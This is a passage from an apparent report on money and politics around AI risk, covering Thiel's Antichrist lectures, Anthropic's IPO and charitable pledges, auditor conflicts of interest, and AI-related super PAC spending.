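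Thiel then argues that a country gains little by banning dangerous research if its rivals carry on, so a complete solution seems to require an authority that can stop the research everywhere. His Antichrist is a ruler, or a whole system of government, that wins this power from frightened people by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* reports that Thiel called Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the antichrist".

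Thiel fears such a government more than AI because he thinks nobody could undo it. Past tyrannies have lost wars, fallen behind richer neighbours, or watched their people flee, but a world government would have no neighbours to defeat it, outgrow it, or take in its people. He told the Hoover Institution that he considers this as large an existential risk as any technological one, and complained that people who worry about such risks usually leave it out.

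The argument is stronger without the religion. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that obtained the San Francisco recordings, found the lectures surprisingly libertarian, with much about government overreach. The movement's own definition of existential risk covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and a permanent world tyranny would surely qualify. Some of the movement's best-known writers have also discussed remedies that would require great force. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing it might take worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

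Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of ending as badly as human extinction, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, and that a world authority would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that the authority has a 6% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be two-thirds as bad as extinction. The authority would then add as much expected harm as it removes, because two-thirds of 6% equals the 4 percentage points it cuts from the AI risk. If the chance of tyranny were any higher, the world would be better off without the authority. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Thiel concedes that such risks are hard to measure because we have only one world.

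### Objections from theologians and from the movement

Theologians have mostly objected to how Thiel reads scripture and Christian history. David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, analysed the Rome lectures for The Verge. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports his view that, without the Greek and the footnotes, Thiel offers "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview". Gibson also rejects Thiel's claim that nobody else talks about the end times, which have preoccupied American Christians for centuries. He thinks Thiel misreads Pope Benedict XVI, whose writing on the apocalypse concerned the future of the church.

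The verse about "peace and safety" is weak support too. Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying those words, so he seems to mean complacent people. Yudkowsky is not complacent, since he tells everybody that they are about to die. A preacher could apply the verse at least as easily to an AI company that assured the public its products were safe.

When Thiel came to Rome to lecture on the Antichrist, two Catholic universities publicly denied hosting the lectures, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas scandalous, though that does not identify an error in his argument.

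In the lectures Thiel also discusses the katechon, the force that holds back the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, and casts the United States as that force. But he admits that anything strong enough to restrain the Antichrist could become the Antichrist, so America is the natural candidate for both. The UnPopulist objects that Thiel's own technology is helping to build the state he fears. Palantir, which he co-founded, sells governments software for combining and searching large collections of data. Krytyka Polityczna's *Peter Thiel, antychryst*, an essay in a Polish left-wing magazine, adds that he counts tax treaties and the policing of bank transfers among the signs of the world state, yet praises the Cold War CIA for acting independently of the State Department. The essay infers that he objects to state power mainly when it costs billionaires money. Even if that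 is true, permanent tyranny would still be a danger, but the inconsistency weakens his account of where that danger lies, because surveillance software would help a would-be world tyrant.

People in the AI risk movement can answer that hardly anything they have won resembles a world government. California's SB 53 makes companies publish safety plans. Export controls are one country's policy towards its rivals. Even a treaty to limit AI training could be modelled on nuclear arms control, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles and remained enemies. Thiel could reply that AI would need far more intrusive inspection, because software is easier to copy and hide than a missile. That worry is reasonable, but the largest training runs still need huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make.

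The movement also considered the risk of tyranny. In Bostrom's 2008 collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes about the danger of permanent totalitarianism and warns against world government. Vitalik Buterin's objection to FLI's policies is a smaller version of Thiel's fear.

The two sides disagree most about how capable AI will become. If Thiel is right that it will matter about as much as the internet did, a world authority would be a far too drastic way to control it. If AI surpasses people at nearly everything, whoever controls the best system could also hold power permanently, and so could the system itself if nobody controls it. An unregulated race might then lead to the outcome Thiel wants to prevent. His argument depends on the modest forecast, but he spends much less time defending it than discussing prophecy.

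Thiel's attacks on Pope Leo XIV raise a further difficulty for his warning about world government. In May 2026 Leo devoted his first encyclical, a letter on church teaching, to AI, and called for stronger international regulation. Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival the next month that this made the pope an unwitting agent of the Chinese Communists, since Americans might listen to him and the Chinese would not. But a rule that China ignores does not create a world government. Thiel can hold both views if he thinks global regulation would help China if it failed and enslave everyone if it succeeded. He would then have to explain why a treaty with inspections, which both countries could leave, would end in one of those two ways.

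The Nashville lectures dealt more with motives. Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*, a Romanian summary of recordings obtained by Politico, reports that Thiel accused Pope Leo and Barack Obama of using fear of AI to become more popular. He claimed that the pope wanted to distract attention from sexual abuse in the church. In the last lecture he called Nashville "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and told his listeners to fight, according to *The Global Capital of Protestantism* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the pope. A sympathetic audience member wrote in The Blaze's *Peter Thiel has everything. Maybe he just wants to be 19 again* (2026) that he suspected most fans were more interested in Thiel's wealth and technological genius than in biblical prophecy.

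### Why he would own part of Anthropic

Thiel's remark about "programmed" employees comes close to calling the movement's ideas brainwashing, and in his lectures he treats effective altruism as a step towards tyranny. Anthropic is closer to effective altruism than any other leading AI company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, although she has said she does not call herself an effective altruist. According to Bug's *Thiel*, a Croatian report on the Aspen festival, Thiel described Anthropic as the winner of the AI race and predicted that it would rig the next US presidential election for the Democrats. He said this four months after Founders Fund became a shareholder in Anthropic.

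The prospect of profit is enough to explain the investment. Anthropic's sales were running at $4 billion a year in July 2025, and it told investors in May 2026 that the rate would pass $50 billion by the end of June, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic valued at $965 bn after latest funding round, eclipsing OpenAI*. The $965 billion valuation included $65 billion of new money, so the existing shares were worth $900 billion. Founders Fund's $1.25 billion had therefore become almost $3 billion on paper in about three months. The firm manages money for outside investors, who expect it to buy shares that will rise, whatever Thiel thinks of Anthropic's philosophy.

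Thiel also seems to sell AI shares when he thinks the price is right. His hedge fund sold all its shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth about $100 million, in the third quarter of 2025. Founders Fund invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently to profit whichever company did better.

A wish to influence Anthropic is a much less likely motive. A 0.33% holding gives an investor almost no say, and other investors supplied 96% of the money in the round. Because the investment was such a small part of the round, it also did little to strengthen a company that Thiel claims to fear. Anthropic could very probably have replaced the $1.25 billion, since its next round raised more than twice the $30 billion it first sought.

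The investment is also more consistent with Thiel's history than it looks. He complained that MIRI had stopped trying to build AI, and Anthropic is building it. He may dislike what Anthropic's founders believe and still admire what they have made. The investment is harder to reconcile with his prediction of a rigged election. Either he was not serious, which is possible since he gets laughs from such audiences, or he is content to profit from a company that he expects to do great harm. The same charge could be made against people in the movement, such as Jaan Tallinn over his shares in DeepMind.

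### Former associates in government

Several people who once worked with Thiel have held senior posts under President Trump. J.D. Vance worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Thiel co-founded. Thiel later gave $15 million to a super PAC that supported Vance's successful 2022 Senate campaign. Michael Kratsios was chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, Thiel Capital, before he joined the first Trump administration in 2017. He became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. That July, he and two other officials presented the administration's AI Action Plan, which aimed to remove regulations. One of the two was David Sacks, who had written a book with Thiel in the 1990s and worked under him at PayPal. Sacks later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

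These jobs and payments are on record. The claim that Thiel directs what his former associates do about AI is only an inference, and nobody has published an instruction from him or policy text he wrote. The evidence against the Horizon fellows was of the same kind, and anyone who finds it too weak to show that Dustin Moskovitz ran Congress should judge the evidence about Thiel the same way.

The administration would probably have opposed AI regulation without any of them. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Marc Andreessen and other investors wanted the same thing. Thiel's money had more effect on who held office than on this policy. Vance had never run for office before 2022, and few first-time Senate candidates start with $15 million from one supporter, though Trump's endorsement also helped him greatly. But Thiel stayed out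 of the 2024 election, so Vance became vice president without new money from him.

Vance has agreed with Thiel about regulation, most visibly at the Paris summit in February 2025, but they disagree about the pope. Vance, who converted to Catholicism in 2019, told The New York Times in May 2025 that the church, unlike the American government, was equipped to give moral leadership on AI. Thiel has reportedly warned in private that Vance risks getting too close to Pope Leo, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). Neither man's representatives answered Politico's questions about the Nashville lectures.

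## Shares in AI companies become the largest promised source of money, 2021 to 2026

Two of the AI risk movement's main donors invested in Anthropic before it had a product and 18 months before ChatGPT was released. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Founders Fund bought in almost five years later, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it set the price for its first public sale of shares on November 18, 2026.

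### From a safety company to a $1.5 trillion listing

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they wanted a company that put safety first and thought leading on safety meant building advanced models themselves. Building them cost far more than a nonprofit could raise. In 2021 few ordinary investors had reason to back such a plan, but Tallinn and Moskovitz already shared the founders' worries.

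Large language models then made Anthropic valuable. Businesses pay to use its model, Claude, especially for writing software. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

FTX's purchase of shares in April 2022 implied that Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion. By September 2025 it was worth $183 billion, and new investments that November raised its valuation to around $350 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Ruwitch (2026) reports a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI's $852 billion in March.

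Early shareholders gained less than these figures suggest, because each new issue of shares reduced their percentage of the company. At FTX's price, $1 million bought about 0.027% of Anthropic. If later rounds cut that to 0.01%, that stake was worth $150 million at the listing. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested a year before FTX, presumably at a lower price, but the value of either man's shares by 2026 is unclear. According to a spokesperson cited by the Associated Press, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

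Some of Anthropic's staff belong to the same circles as these investors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that co-founder Ben Mann wrote a blog post in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But 30 people are a small part of a company that had 5,300 employees by September. The ties seem to be closest among the founders and early staff, who tend to own the most shares.

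### What each party has promised

The table values the promised Anthropic shares at $83 each, the listing price. The figures for staff and for the company's matching gifts come from a TechCrunch estimate that used a price of about $95, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source | Legal form | Paper value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | personal pledges to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion |
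| Public Benefit Fund | a company that Anthropic owns, with 5% of Anthropic's shares | about $71 billion |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | shares that the company has reserved | about $46 billion |
| Anthropic's staff | individual pledges of shares | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI | about $222 billion, at OpenAI's March 2026 value |

The founders' pledge implies that the seven of them own about $140 billion of Anthropic, or $20 billion each, and that each would still have $4 billion after giving away 80%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they jointly direct a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. These votes do not depend on how many ordinary shares the founders own, so they can give most of those shares away and keep control of the company.

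Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026. It is a limited liability company, not a charity. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or file public tax returns. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told AFP for *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them.

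The board may give the fund another 2% of Anthropic each time the company's value rises by 50%. The first such rise would take the share price to $124.50 and make a 2% stake worth about $42 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the money could go to nonprofits, payments for particular groups of people, or easing AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but this limit doesn't cover the company's other political gifts.

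The staff programme probably matters more to the AI risk movement, because employees choose the recipients. Anthropic adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each share donated by newer ones. If an early employee with $10 million of stock pledges half, Anthropic adds $15 million and the employee decides where the full $20 million goes. The company had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so around two-thirds of the pledged value came from employees eligible for the three-to-one match.

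The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and appoints its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion. If the foundation still owned 26% in March 2026, its stake was worth about $222 billion at that month's valuation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "practical technical solutions for AI resilience", without saying how much would go to each. The foundation and the company have almost the same directors, and the foundation has no particular tie to the AI risk movement.

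The Anthropic shares in the table add up to just under $250 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. The founders' pledge alone is 14 times that amount, and the Anthropic total is about 31 times. But Coefficient's total consists of grants, while nearly all of the $250 billion is still in shares.

### From paper value to grants

Most of the donors cannot sell most of their shares yet. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must schedule each sale in advance, usually 60 days ahead. WFTV reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

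The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they may transfer up to 29% of their shares from about May 2027 and the rest by November 2027. At the listing price, 29% is worth about $41 billion, so the founders could start giving on a large scale in 2027, though nothing requires them to start then.

The share price may have changed greatly by then. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares rose from $83 to $115 and closed at about $97, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Between the day's peak and its close, the paper value of the founders' pledge fell by $24 billion, three times what Coefficient has given in its history. The next morning the shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened. Eight of the ten largest US listings of 2026 were already trading below their offer price.

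Heavy giving could also push the price down. The table includes about 3 billion Anthropic shares, three times as many as the 980 million in the public offering. Charities usually sell donated stock soon after receiving it, and they would be competing with employees and investors selling their own shares. Anthropic's shares are much easier to sell than Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens were, but donors still cannot sell such a large holding at the quoted price within a few weeks.

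Tax law favours donating shares directly over selling them and donating the proceeds, as it does for crypto tokens. A Californian at the top rates might lose about 37% of the gain to tax by selling first. But tax relief is a weak reason for a founder to give away 80%. Suppose a founder gives $16 billion in shares and sells the other $4 billion, which is his only income. He can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of his income, or $1.2 billion, so he gets no deduction for more than 90% of the gift. He also owes no tax on the gains while he keeps the shares, so he can put off the gift for years.

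Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds. A gift to such a fund is final, but the law sets no deadline for the fund to pay the money out.

The founders could also change their minds. A general promise to give to charity is rarely enforceable, and the pledge does not commit them to any recipient or date. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

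Moskovitz and Tuna, who are among the most committed donors of their generation, are a useful comparison. In 2010 they promised to give away at least half of their fortune. Observer reports that they have since given more than $5 billion, while their foundation, Good Ventures, holds about $10 billion. After about 16 years, then, charities had received about a third of the money the couple had given or set aside.

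The share that will go to AI risk is the hardest part to estimate. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that effective altruist groups and AI safety research will do well. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has instead mentioned disease research and sharing the prosperity that AI creates, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Effective altruists also support other causes. The FTX Future Fund, which they ran to benefit the long-term future, reported that only 15% of its money went to AI.

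The next table shows how much these uncertainties matter. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which has not named AI risk as a cause, and starts from the remaining $178 billion in pledges and matching gifts. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price falls by | 80%, leaving $36 billion | 50%, leaving $89 billion | nothing, leaving $178 billion |
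| Charities receive within ten years | 25%, or $8.9 billion | 50%, or $44.5 billion | 80%, or $142 billion |
| AI risk receives | 5%, or $0.4 billion | 15%, or $6.7 billion | 30%, or $43 billion |
| Yearly average for AI risk | $45 million | $670 million | $4.3 billion |

In the low case, the movement would receive less than half of the estimated $111.2 million the field spent in 2024. In the middle case, it would receive six times that sum, roughly what Coefficient has given to all its causes in an average year. This is still less than 0.5 per cent of the $178 billion a year.

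The field could not easily spend the high case's $4.3 billion a year. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so it would amount to $3.9 million for each of them. Some of the money could pay for computing power, but much of the rest would have to wait until organisations had found and trained more people. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

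Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in "intended philanthropy". Her figure measures what the owners say they want to give to all causes, and most of the losses in the table happen after they state that intention.

### Money already granted

Much less money has reached people working on AI risk so far. The clearest large example is Coefficient's 2026 commitment of up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. According to Observer, it is Coefficient's biggest grant for technical AI safety. The full amount would exceed the whole field's estimated spending in 2024, but Resolution may not receive all of it. Coefficient's money has come mostly from Facebook shares, so the grant doesn't show that Anthropic wealth has reached the field.

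Coefficient has also begun spending in expectation of that wealth. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, explaining that it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveWell mostly supports global health, so the first visible effect of the expected money was outside AI.

Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying how AI affects workers, and it shares a second $200 million programme, for health and farming, with the Gates Foundation. It also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco around the time of the listing. None of this money is for AI risk. In September 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit opened a $50 million grant programme for community groups working on AI literacy, local innovation and economic opportunity (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

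Some employees have probably donated already. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and some of them may have donated the proceeds. The company's accounts give a rough upper limit of about $3 billion for its own gifts of stock in the third quarter. That is the difference between its operating loss of $567 million and its adjusted profit of $2.46 billion, which excludes stock pay and charitable gifts of shares. The gifts it recorded were probably smaller, since stock pay may account for most of the difference. If employees used donor-advised funds, it is hard to trace where the shares went.

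### When the auditor's donors own the company

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the dangers of its models. In the new version, Anthropic recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and says these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer suggests that nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, might do these reviews.

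Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the revision. On LessWrong, he acknowledged the difficulty that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

A rule against financial interests does not deal with this. A testing group with a budget of $10 million could receive $4 million of it in cash from Anthropic employees and still comply, because it owns no Anthropic shares. If the group then found that a new model was dangerous, its director could see, without pressure from anyone, that publishing the result might annoy some donors and lower Anthropic's share price. If the price fell by a quarter, even donors who admired the report would have a quarter less to give.

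People in the movement already disagree about whether such pressure affects grants. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president. But a funder could also reject PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work.

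Moskovitz and Tuna can answer that they no longer stand to profit from Anthropic. This is a good reply to a charge of greed but a weaker one to Elmore, because their nonprofit can presumably give away more if Anthropic prospers. Open Philanthropy has funded critics of the AI industry, including $15.9 million for MIRI, which also wants companies to stop. But most of that money came before Anthropic existed, so it is weak evidence of what Coefficient would do now.

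Transformer says MIRI and PauseAI are unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money, and quotes a forum commenter who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer has an interest here too, since it discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. The prediction is plausible even if every donor is honest. People who thought Anthropic should shut down would mostly not have joined it, so its staff are likely to favour research and moderate rules over a ban.

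Karnofsky's position fits this pattern. He argues for helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Critics see motivated reasoning, since the advice suits his employer. His defenders could answer that companies are much more likely to adopt such measures, and that a modest safeguard in use may prevent more harm than a pause that nobody agrees to. The advice may be sound, but a movement funded by Anthropic's shareholders might still hear too little of the case against it.

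The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, argues that people who judge actions only by their results can easily persuade themselves that what benefits them is good for everybody. A donor might, for example, buy a mansion on the theory that it will impress other rich people and draw them to the cause. She also mentions a former employee who was asked in his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on his answer, then resigned before he received any shares.

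The pledges are a partial answer to Stock. Someone who only wanted to be rich would not promise to give away 80% of a fortune, though the founders would each keep billions. But the pledges make a different kind of self-deception easier. A founder who plans to spend $16 billion on saving lives has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise. Delaying a dangerous model would then seem to reduce the number of lives saved as well as profits, and with sums this large, almost any delay could look unjustified.

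Anthropic seems to recognise part of this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money will make it harder to keep people committed to the mission. Candidates' answers cannot establish how employees would behave with their own savings at stake, but the question is some evidence that managers take the conflict seriously.

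A better argument in defence of the new money is that it comes from many donors. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme. A critic whom most of them dislike may still find twenty engineers who agree with him, and with three-to-one matching, their donations could fund a small group for years. This was impossible when two or three grantmakers made most of the funding decisions.

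Donors could also reduce the pressure by giving several years' money at once, as Buterin did with FLI, making it independent of him. But even FLI is linked to Anthropic, because Tallinn, one of its directors, was among the company's first investors.

### How the new money differs from FTX's

Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune consisted largely of tokens and shares in his own companies, and Alameda had been spending customers' deposits. Anthropic sells a product that people use, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. But the pledged shares could still lose most of their value without any fraud if sales grew more slowly than expected. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its yearly sales, judging by its third quarter. The company has also promised to spend roughly $450 billion on computing over the next seven to ten years, and thezvi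 thinks the total is nearer $800 billion.

Recipients should be much safer legally. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts of honestly earned shares would not face clawbacks even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is very probably right about employees' gifts, unless a donor was already insolvent. Anthropic's own gifts would be more exposed if the company went bankrupt, as FTX's were, but it has so much cash that it is nowhere near bankruptcy.

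The new money is also spread among more donors. One man's decisions brought down the Future Fund, whereas the Anthropic money belongs to seven founders, thousands of employees and a company fund. But they all own the same stock, so a bad year for Anthropic would make them all poorer at once, and it would probably hurt the OpenAI Foundation as well. Having 50 donors from Anthropic protects a charity against one of them losing interest, but very little against a crash.

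Some grantees have changed their habits since 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play a large part. Sam Anschell of Coefficient has urged organisations to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money brings more press attention. Coefficient has opened its own funds to outside donors who give at least $250,000 a year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he does not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant", but newly rich engineers with little free time may well let it decide where their donations go.

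Other changes could repeat the earlier mistake of relying on money before it arrives. Kaufman has argued that if a charity will receive a great deal of money next year, a donation is worth more now, while the charity is still short of funds. This makes sense for a single donor, but if many donors and charities follow the advice, they will hire people and sign leases before the shares can be sold. The Future Fund's grantees made a similar mistake when they left jobs for money that never came. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared more cheaply by spending months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. It has found a way to supply many more of the mobile phones that its recipients need.

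## Election spending by crypto, venture and AI money, 2023 to 2026

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, spent more than $133 million in the 2024 US elections, more than the whole AI safety field spent that year by the usual estimate. It sought friendlier rules for crypto and took no position on AI. A year later, investors in AI copied its method to oppose the AI risk movement's proposals.

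### How Fairshake worked

A few companies supplied most of Fairshake's money. Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024) shows that by August 2024 the crypto exchange Coinbase had given $48.5 million to Fairshake and its two affiliates, and the payments company Ripple had given Fairshake $45 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in crypto, added $25 million in May, according to Fortune (2024).

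Fairshake funded one affiliate that backed Democrats and another that backed Republicans, so it could support allies and oppose critics in both parties. The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* reports that the affiliates' advertisements did not mention crypto. Few voters chose a candidate because of crypto policy, and an advertisement about it would have revealed who was paying and why. The advertisements instead covered issues that might sway voters in each district. The candidates knew where the money came from.

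Fairshake's total was about 5% of the $2.72 billion that the FEC (2025) recorded for all super PACs in that election, but it spent heavily against individual candidates. It spent more than $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a banking committee chair who distrusted crypto and who lost his Ohio Senate seat.

### Whether it changed results

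Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". The claim is doubtful, because Brown lost by about four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11, so he did much better than his party. Porter finished about 16 points short of a place in the final round, a gap that the advertisements probably do not explain.

Brown then ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026. Crypto groups spent $64 million against him, more than in his previous race, and he won by about four points. His opponent was different and Trump was not on the ballot, so comparing the two races is only a rough test of the spending's effect. The simplest explanation for the two results is that the national mood mattered more than the advertisements in both years.

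Fairshake's high success rate is no better as evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 91% of its 2024 races and in 86 of 93 in 2026. White, a long-standing critic of the industry, divided the 2026 races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races they were favoured to win but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to losers. Fairshake did better in primaries, where fewer people vote and many know little about the candidates. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that backed winners.

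The better argument for Fairshake's importance is that it may have influenced legislators who never faced its advertisements. A member of Congress who had watched Brown lose could avoid being targeted too by voting for a crypto bill that hardly any constituent had heard of. In 2025 Congress passed the industry's bill on stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, with the votes of 18 Democratic senators. Some of them presumably liked the bill, and nobody can tell from the votes how many feared Fairshake. Brown himself softened, and CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* quotes him as saying in the 2026 campaign that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy". But any fear of Fairshake had limits, since Democrats blocked the industry's larger bill that September.

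### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the group's filings, describes it as explicitly modelled on Fairshake. The group has a Democratic affiliate, Think Big, a Republican one, American Mission, and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, runs the group with Josh Vlasto, who had been Fairshake's spokesman.

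The group said in its launch press release that it would "support candidates aligned with the pro-AI agenda" (quoted in Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026) that it supports politicians who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI". He said it would protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". Most of the group's advertisements did not mention AI, just as Fairshake's had not mentioned crypto.

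According to NOTUS, the group claimed that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee had reported about $50 million. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to the nonprofit. By Citation Needed's count, the super PACs raised $80.8 million over the whole election cycle, including $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans. The two venture capitalists gave more than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

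OpenAI says it is independent of the group and does not appear among the main donors. Its head of global policy helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI.

### The dispute over state AI laws

The "national framework" in Leading the Future's statements means a federal law that would override state AI laws. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the closest thing the United States had to rules for the most capable models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban.

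Supporters of one national rule argue that a company can't easily sell a different model in each state, so the strictest state sets policy for everyone. They also worry about what fifty sets of rules would cost start-ups. Opponents reply that a federal law that cancels the state laws and puts little in their place would leave the most powerful systems with no legal safeguards. States can also act within a year or two, and Congress may learn from what works.

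The two sides' stated positions are closer than this suggests. Dario Amodei would prefer a federal standard too, and in June 2026 he proposed that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Leading the Future has promised "strong and smart guardrails". They disagree about what a federal law should require and whether states should wait for it instead of passing their own laws. A strict federal law could give the AI risk movement more than any state has, but the movement would lose SB 53 and the RAISE Act if a federal law with no real requirements replaced them.

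### Public First and Anthropic's gift

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First's structure mirrors that of its opponent. A nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both.

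Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. The gift was tiny compared with the company's value, but it was the largest the group had disclosed. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* quotes the company's explanation that "we don't want to sit on the sidelines". Newspapers took the gift to be campaign money, as her headline shows.

That spring, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said publicly that this gift could not be used in any federal, state or local election.

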